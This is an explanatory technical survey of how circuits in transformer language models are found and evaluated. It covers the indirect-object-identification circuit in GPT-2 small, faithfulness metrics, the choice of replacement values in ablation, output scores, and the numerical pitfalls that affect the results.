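# Methodological pitfalls in evaluating circuits in transformers

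## What is a circuit, and how is one found and tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and much of it involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that researchers claim carries out a given task, such as making a verb agree with its subject or choosing the right name to end a sentence. If a few dozen components carry out the task, researchers can study those and ignore the rest of the network.

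A circuit is useful only if it reflects what the network does. Researchers find circuits by switching off or replacing parts of a model and measuring what changes. They have to choose which prompts to use, what to replace the parts with, and how to score the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much the scores depend on the circuit and how much they depend on these choices.

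### The transformer as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next. Inside a transformer, each position has a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Components read from the stream and add their results back to it. An attention head moves information between positions by spreading weights over the current and earlier tokens and copying information from those with the most weight. Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens. An MLP layer is a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately.

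Because components only add to the residual stream, the input to each one is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to represent the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. Changing one term in a node's sum alters a single edge and leaves the sending node's other edges unchanged.

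The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most early circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for 144 heads and 12 MLPs in total. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in its graph. There are so many because every node connects to every node downstream of it, and because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies.

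### The IOI task, and what it means to patch a head

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

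Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference for GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It gave the right name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it does not measure how that half is distributed.

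A clean prompt like this one must be paired with a corrupted one. In the IOI work, the corrupted prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is unchanged and a name should still follow, but there is no right answer because no name repeats.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves one head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces that head's output with the saved one, and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference falls well below its normal value, the head was carrying something that mattered for choosing Mary over John. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the method detects only differences between the two prompts. Both IOI prompts call for a name,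 so components that only establish that a name comes next will look unimportant.

Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the corrupted output along only chosen paths. This let them distinguish heads that write directly to the model's output from heads that act through other heads.

### The IOI circuit as published in 2022

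The researchers worked backward from the logits. Corrupting three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head) sharply lowered the logit difference, and corrupting two others (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. They then looked for the heads that influence those, and repeated this step back toward the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Reported part in the example sentence |
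|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "and" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route: at the second "John", attend to the "and" after the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last token, "for", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
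| Name mover heads | At "for", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Move names mainly when the regular name movers are out of action |

A circuit claim consists of a list of components and an explanation of what each one does, and the two rest on different evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues measured an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also simulated each head attending fully to a single name, and found that the name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they listed checks they had skipped for lack of time.

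To the researchers' surprise, ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over. The researchers added the eight backup heads with the largest effect to the circuit. They left the MLP layers intact throughout their work on the heads. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The "circuit of 26 heads" is therefore 26 heads running inside an intact stack of MLP layers.

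Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by keeping it intact and replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts of the same template. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues later showed that this figure depends on the measuring method.

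### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit with its complement ablated, and F for the average logit difference. Faithfulness asks that F(C) be close to F(M). The usual way to report it is the logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100% × F(C) / F(M)

At 100% the circuit matches the model, and below 0% it prefers the wrong name. Many later studies first subtract the score of the empty circuit, F(∅), in which every component is ablated:

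normalized faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, the two formulas should nearly agree, because nothing in that prompt favors Mary or John and F(∅) should be near zero. They differ when the corrupted prompt points to the opposite answer. For example, if the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit 0, the first formula gives 0% and the second gives 50%.

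A circuit can also score above 100%, most easily by leaving out components that work against the right answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria to the heads a model uses to learn a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, and the final set of 189 did better alone than the intact model. Whether a score above 100% counts as success depends on the aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals, finding the components that help performance and finding all those that affect it in either direction. Their benchmark for interpretability methods, *MIB*, scores each goal separately.

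A circuit is complete if it contains everything in the model that serves the task. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices for the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Completeness can be tested by ablating the same components in the circuit C and the model M and comparing the results: for every subset K of C, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K ablated as well". In the example, ablating the known mechanism disables the circuit, but the model can still do the task with the other mechanism, so the gap is large.

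The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added nodes to K one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by the study's strictest test. Faithfulness looks even weaker as evidence when the full circuit is compared with a smaller, naive circuit that the study also tested, which has no backup or negative name movers. The naive circuit's score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, yet random and group ablations readily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete.

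Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each node v in the circuit C, there should be some subset K of the other nodes such that removing v after K has a large effect: |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large. K is removed first because redundant heads can mask one another's effects. This makes the criterion lenient, since the researcher can search for a K that makes v's effect large, and a circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest one that would work. Every node in the IOI circuit passed, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

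### Keeping only the circuit, or removing only the circuit

To test faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behavior survives, which shows whether the circuit is sufficient. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and check that the behavior disappears. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a model has two parallel mechanisms that can each produce the behavior, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works when it is ablated.

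The same asymmetry affects single components during the search, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If component C fires only when both A and B do (an AND gate), corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behavior, so corruption identifies both. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't recover the behavior, because the other is still corrupted. If C fires when either A or B does (an OR gate), restoring one is enough, but corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who only corrupts single components will miss both. Heads that depend on each other in series resemble the AND gate, and backup heads resemble the OR gate.

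Two tests of a circuit's sufficiency may give different results. The first corrupts everything outside the circuit during a clean run, and the second inserts the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that in the second test the clean signal can spread through edges outside the circuit, so those edges can contribute to the output in a way the first test prevents.

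### How automated methods choose edges

Finding the IOI circuit took many manual experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back toward the input. At each node, it replaces the activation on one incoming edge at a time with the corrupted one and measures how far the model's predictions are from the original, usually by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. If the replacement increases this difference by less than a preset threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next edge on the reduced graph. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000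 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had also found. The algorithm runs the model at least once per edge.

Attribution patching reduces the computation by estimating the effects of patching instead of measuring each one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in activation, corrupted minus clean, by the gradient of the score, which is how steeply the score responds to a tiny change in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge, and the edges with the largest estimated effects become the circuit. The estimates assume that the score changes linearly with the activation. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they matched true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27),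 although EAP recovered the manually found circuits about as well as ACDC or better.

The linear approximation is least accurate where the gradient at the clean prompt is near zero but a larger change would affect the output. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, therefore averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) between the corrupted prompt's input embeddings and the clean prompt's.

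Learning a mask turns the search for a circuit into an optimization problem. In Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.), each edge has a weight z between 0 and 1 and transmits z times its clean activation plus (1 − z) times its corrupted activation. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to keep the output close to the full model's while reducing the number of open edges. A cutoff such as 0.5 then determines which edges stay in the circuit. Unlike EAP, this method accounts for how edges work in combination. Masks can also be learned for nodes, and in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) they produced much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at equal task performance.

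No family of discovery methods has replaced the others. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed best on average, with plain EAP and a mask method competitive. Exact patching of each edge, which EAP approximates, was not always best. One likely reason is that the effects of removing single edges do not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) packages thirteen discovery algorithms in one library and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

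### Where the choices come in

Automation removes the manual labor, but researchers still make most of the decisions. They choose the behavior, write the prompts, and choose the corrupted prompts, which largely define the task. For instance, Hanna and colleagues corrupt an IOI prompt by changing only the second "John" to a third name, which isolates components that respond to the repetition. Wang and colleagues changed all the names, which also brings in components that carry the names themselves.

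Researchers also choose the graph, which can treat heads as whole units or separate their inputs, and can group all token positions together or treat each on its own. They choose the replacement value, the score, and the threshold or target size that decides when to stop cutting. Some of these choices look like technicalities but still change the result. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order in which ACDC visited a node's incoming edges affected the outcome, and on the IOI task their runs missed the negative name movers altogether when the score was logit difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore use "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on the method that produced it. Miller and colleagues compared the patching set-ups of seven well-known studies on six such choices and found that no two were the same.

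## How much does a faithfulness score depend on how it is measured?

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. That figure depends on how they isolated the circuit from the rest of the model, and other reasonable methods give very different figures for the same 26 heads. Miller and colleagues grouped the decisions involved into six choices, then varied those choices while re-measuring three published circuits.

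### The six choices

The table lists the choices, with the settings behind the 87% figure and those of the ACDC algorithm for comparison.

| Choice | Options | IOI test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | Nodes | Edges |
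| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled activation, random noise | Mean | Resampled |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| Set ablated or restored | The circuit, or its complement | Complement | Complement |

There are four possible tests, because either the circuit or its complement can be patched, and in either direction. Three are the test of necessity and the two tests of sufficiency already described. The fourth restores the complement's clean activations in a corrupted run, which should not bring the behavior back.

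Miller and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies, and no two match on all six choices, though some pairs differ in only one. For example, ACDC and the study of the year-completion task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") differ only in whether they ablate single edges or longer paths. Differences in faithfulness scores across these studies can therefore reflect the methods as well as the circuits.

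In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed a toy model that passes or fails the minimality test depending on granularity, or how finely the model is divided into nodes. One node does the task alone, while two others always output −1 and +1 and cancel out. The full model passes if those two are treated as separate nodes, because removing either one spoils the result, but fails if they are treated as a single node, because removing it changes nothing.

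### The IOI circuit, measured again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a graph of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those missing from the published graph, such as the connections from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the graph, at the token positions the circuit specifies and with mean replacement, and reported an average faithfulness score close to 150%.

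That is worse than 87%, since a perfectly faithful circuit scores 100%. The isolated circuit favors the right name about 1.5 times as strongly as the full model does, so the edges outside it must, on balance, reduce the model's preference for that name. The edge-level test also best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

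Miller and colleagues found that the score also rises steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over about seven three-name prompts per template. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains information about particular names and pushes the model toward particular wrong answers, whereas a larger average only removes information. They also suspect that the small dataset was an accident, because the public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among the templates.

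Finally, the score depends on the order of the names. The IOI circuit scores systematically higher on BABA prompts, where the right name comes second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"), than on ABBA prompts, where it comes first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order. The name mover head 9.9 appears in both clusters but receives different signals. In BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the right name as the second item of a pair, which cannot identify the right name in ABBA prompts. An automated language-model pipeline wrote these descriptions, and the study did not test whether the difference in signals explains the gap in scores.

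If GPT-2 small does treat the two orders differently, a single percentage for both averages over two mechanisms. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) separates the orders because the two names swap places, so a circuit that specifies token positions cannot cover both. Other models may not need the split. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia-160M cluster by the wording of the template rather than by name order, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that ABBA and BABA prompts share a cluster in both Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model.

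### The docstring and sports-player circuits

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One is the docstring circuit, found in a four-layer attention-only model. Given a Python function and the start of its documentation, the model must name the next argument. The original study used node-level resample ablation and measured how often the right argument had the highest logit, which was 58% for the circuit and 56% for the full model. The researchers would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had used edge-level resample ablation, and more if they had used edge-level mean ablation. They also listed the positions where each part of the circuit acts, but did not enforce them in the test. When Miller and colleagues did, the score dropped sharply, which suggests that the circuit relies on computation at positions its description leaves out.

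The sports-player circuit comes from Pythia 2.8B, on a task where the model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model leaves accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit have 0% accuracy. The replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they remove evidence for the right answer and add evidence for a wrong one. Subtracting the fully ablated model's score from the circuit's does not help here, because both are zero.

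This does not refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit instead of its complement, performance collapsed with both replacement values, which supports the study's conclusion about where recall happens.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The score F(C) / F(M) is a ratio of averages: Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts first and then divided. The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average. With M(x) for the full model's logit difference on prompt x, and C(x) for the isolated circuit's:

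average of ratios = 100% × average of [C(x) / M(x)]

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The ratios for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averaging the ratios counts both prompts equally, whereas the ratio of the averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second.

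On the IOI circuit, the average of ratios is substantially higher than the ratio of averages. A peer reviewer of the IOI paper had raised the issue, and the response to the review was that the order of operations made no difference because averaging is linear. That is true when subtracting one logit from another, but not when dividing by a quantity that changes from prompt to prompt.

Both formulas are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the empty circuit's score from each of two averages, then divides one result by the other. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) follows the MIB benchmark in computing a fraction for each prompt, then averaging the fractions.

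Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but a ratio can become extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can also score badly because it ranks the names correctly when the full model does not. For example, if the full model's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is −2,000%. GPT-2 small ranks the names wrongly on some IOI prompts, and a few such ratios can dominate the average.

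### The spread across single prompts

Even with the method fixed, the IOI circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt. Using node-level mean ablation, much as in the original test, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The interquartile range was up to 50 percentage points. The docstring circuit's score also varied widely between prompts when they measured it by the probability of the right answer.

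The extreme values probably reveal little about the circuit. A score of 10,000% means the circuit's logit difference is 100 times the full model's, which is likely only when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The interquartile range is harder to dismiss, because a few outliers hardly affect it.

An average can hide this spread because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1 on one and 5 on the other. Both formulas give 100%, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute errors would show the mismatch. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the average partly because very high scores offset very low ones, and they recommend also reporting worst-case performance.

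*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results for each prompt separately, using a different circuit of neurons for each. At 20 neurons, faithfulness averaged 1.01 over 16 prompts, and 14 of the circuits scored at least 0.95. The average therefore fairly describes most of the circuits, which readers could not have known from the average alone.

### Logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL divergence

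All the scores so far depend on some measure of the model's output. Accuracy is the easiest to understand, but it changes only when the top answer changes. If ablation shrinks the logit difference between the two leading answers from 3 to 0.1, accuracy stays the same. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, uses logit difference, comparing the right token with the two most probable wrong ones. Logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so researchers can divide it among the components that write to the stream. Probability isn't close to linear because each token's probability depends on the logits of all the tokens.

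Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of metric can change which components seem important. They corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", restored one head's clean output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. With logit difference or KL divergence, they detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but with probability they missed 11.10.

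This happens because probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the correct name from the original prompt has an average probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a negative head was −0.027, which a head could reach only by pushing the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 fell short at −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names for the corrupted prompt, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and probability detected neither negative head. Logit difference still detected both because it can fall below zero.

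Zhang and Nanda found another disagreement in factual recall, where GPT-2 XL completes prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in". An earlier study had proposed that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at each position and compared the total effect at that token with the effect at the subject's middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

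Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and advise against probability. Logit difference ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which is useful if the circuit is supposed to explain only the choice between names. But it does not guarantee that a search will find negative heads, since the ACDC runs that missed the negative name movers also used it. ACDC probably missed them because it keeps an edge only if removing it makes the score worse, and removing a negative head improves the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda instead looked for large effects in either direction.

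KL divergence covers the whole output distribution and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, so Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable alternative. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values in Pythia-160M, where rounding turns some tiny probabilities into zeros. The paper's experiments with KL still led to the same broad conclusions as those with logit or probability differences.

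Rounding also affects finite values. Most edges hardly change the output, so their true KL scores are tiny, and the standard formula computes them as a sum of much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked the edge scores from Miller and colleagues' software library. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. At default precision, 19% of scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for the task with years, and 59% for IOI in the larger GPT-2 medium, where the true scores are smaller. The errors were concentrated in scores below about one millionth, and in all three settings the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the correct ones.

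These errors matter little for a small circuit of the strongest edges, but they can change which weak edges pass a very low threshold. At half precision, a number format that saves memory, the errors also affect the strong edges, and in GPT-2 medium only 38% of the top 1,000 edges were correct. Computing KL directly from the logits with a more stable formula removed nearly all the errors.

### Newer models and a counterexample

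*Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in newer models. The study trains models further so that a behavior runs through fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Mean ablation had been more lenient for the IOI and sports-player circuits, so neither method reliably gives higher scores. Circuits from models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of the edges was ablated. Those whose scores held up under other replacement values generally kept most of the graph. Sensitivity therefore seems to grow with the amount ablated, which would make scores for small circuits in large models especially dependent on the replacement value.

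*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides a counterexample in which the choice of replacement value did not change the result. It studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one made the models return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean, or a value chosen for each prompt. This test ablated a few heads and left the rest of the model running, whereas the IOI test replaced everything outside the circuit. For the sports-player circuit, too, the replacement value mattered when everything outside the circuit was ablated but not when the circuit itself was. Tests of necessity may well be less sensitive to the replacement value than tests of sufficiency, although two cases cannot establish a rule and accuracy at 0% or 100% would hide small differences.

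### Which choices have a right answer

Some measurement choices depend on the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues hold that researchers should test a circuit defined by edges with edge ablation, and a circuit defined at particular token positions at those positions. Otherwise the test leaves in place connections that the circuit excludes. The direction of ablation and the set of components to ablate depend on whether the claim is about necessity or sufficiency. For mean ablation, it is better to compute the mean over more prompts, because a small sample gives a noisy estimate.

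No replacement value is correct until the researcher defines the task more precisely than a set of prompts can. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation over similar prompts if it should only choose between the names. In small models compiled from known programs, they showed that even the correct circuit depends on this choice. A reader of their blog post objected that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct kind of ablation, and the reply was that they had meant to make the same point.

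The choice of output score also depends on the claim. Logit difference suits a claim about choosing between two names, and KL divergence suits a claim about the whole output distribution.

When a claim can be tested with several measurement methods, researchers can report results from more than one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of the same set of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions.

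## What should replace a removed component?

Removing a component from a transformer means replacing its output with something else, because later components still receive a sum that includes that output. An ideal replacement would remove the component's contribution and have no effect of its own. Zeros, noise, average activations and activations from other inputs all fall short of this in different ways.

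### Zero and noise

Zero ablation deletes everything a component writes. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components have adapted to that vector during training, and zero ablation removes it along with the information specific to the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Zero can be neutral in a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that dropout also encourages a network to spread its computation over redundant parts, which makes it harder to analyze.

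Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how far a replacement goes. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute, and found one or two neurons per model that carry about half of the verdict. For such a neuron, they place any replacement value v on a scale:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement being tested, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the midpoint of the two. The unchanged activation has a dose of +1, the partner's has −1, and the midpoint has 0. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation then has a dose of −3, so the ablated neuron signals falsehood much more strongly than it does on the false statement. The doses from replacing the activation with zero or the dataset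 mean vary between prompts, and neither replacement is calibrated to remove exactly the signal. The scale measures only one signal in one neuron, so a replacement with a dose between −1 and +1 can still be unusual in other ways.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, and the model then computes corrupted activations from them. The noise can push these activations far from their normal values. It can also remove too little information, because the original embedding is still part of the noisy one.

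### Averages and borrowed activations

Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range. Miller and colleagues explain that both delete only the information that varies across the source prompts.

A component's mean activation may be a value it never takes. If a neuron is always either 0 or 10, its mean may be 5, and later components may respond to 5 in a way that fits neither case. Means can also leak information. The IOI prompts vary in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

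A resampled activation is one the model produced on another prompt, but it may be inconsistent with the activations around it. The other prompt can be a paired corrupted prompt, which shares most of its words with the original, or an unrelated prompt for the same task. Unrelated prompts do little harm on Greater-Than, a year-completion task, because all its prompts share one template. IOI has many templates, so an unrelated prompt may have different words at almost every position. In one of Li and Janson's comparisons, the optimized circuit's loss when resampling from unrelated prompts was 0.06 for Greater-Than and 1.78 for IOI.

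Pairing reduces the contradictions, but a paired prompt still contains information about the original because the two share many words. Some tasks also have no suitable pairs. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every token after "is" moves by one position.

Li and Janson consider it impractical to require that replacing an internal component keep the network within its normal range of activations. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that the network has never produced. Li and Janson instead ask how much of the damage comes from losing information and how much from the replacement.

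### The constant that does least damage

Some researchers call the loss of information from replacing a component *deletion* and the harm from misleading replacement values *spoofing*. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and two possible answers, and one component alone determines the answer. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the original output. If a researcher inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the KL divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second also supplies false information.

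Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal, averaged over the task's prompts:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two, here as KL divergence. No formula gives the best constant, a*, for a real transformer, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

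The argument for using a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss, is based on total ablation, in which the replacement is independent of the current prompt. Zero, the mean and activations from unrelated prompts all qualify, but activations from a paired corrupted prompt do not. The expected loss under any total ablation is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and none of those can be lower than the loss from a*. If another method does more damage than a*, missing information cannot explain the difference, because a* also carries no information about the current prompt. The mean is the optimal constant in one special case, when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance.

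Li and Janson applied six replacements to each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers on the IOI task.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Unrelated IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
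| Paired corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation is avoidable. The optimal constant's ranking of components is also the closest to the paired prompt's. The two methods' losses are close for the median component, but the paired prompt's average loss is about eight times as high, so most of that gap must come from the half of the components where the losses differ more.

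The same pattern holds for whole circuits. With circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with the mean, and 88% lower than with unrelated prompts. It was also the lowest of the four on Greater-Than. The advantage over the mean and unrelated prompts follows from the definition of optimal ablation. The advantage over paired prompts is more informative, because paired prompts did worse even though they can leak useful information.

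Optimal ablation also changed a result about factual recall. Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" from GPT-2 XL, then restored MLP outputs and measured how much of the lost probability returned. With noise as the replacement, restoring five MLP layers at only the last subject token recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all subject tokens. With a fitted constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%. The special role of the last subject token therefore depends on the replacement value, and Zhang and Nanda had already found that it depends on the output score. Noise also hid the subject less completely, leaving the right answer with an average probability of 12.3%, compared with 8.7% under the constant and 30.6% in the intact model.

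### Can a fitted constant hide a component's importance?

A fitted constant can carry information about the task, even though it carries none about the individual prompt. If a head only establishes that the answer will be a name, a constant can do the same on every IOI prompt, and the head will appear unimportant. Replacing the head's output with its mean can hide the head's importance in the same way, but a fitted constant may be worse because gradient descent optimizes it for performance on the task.

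Replacing a component with a constant might also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson concede this, but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. This argument is weaker for IOI, where backup heads are known to take over from the name movers.

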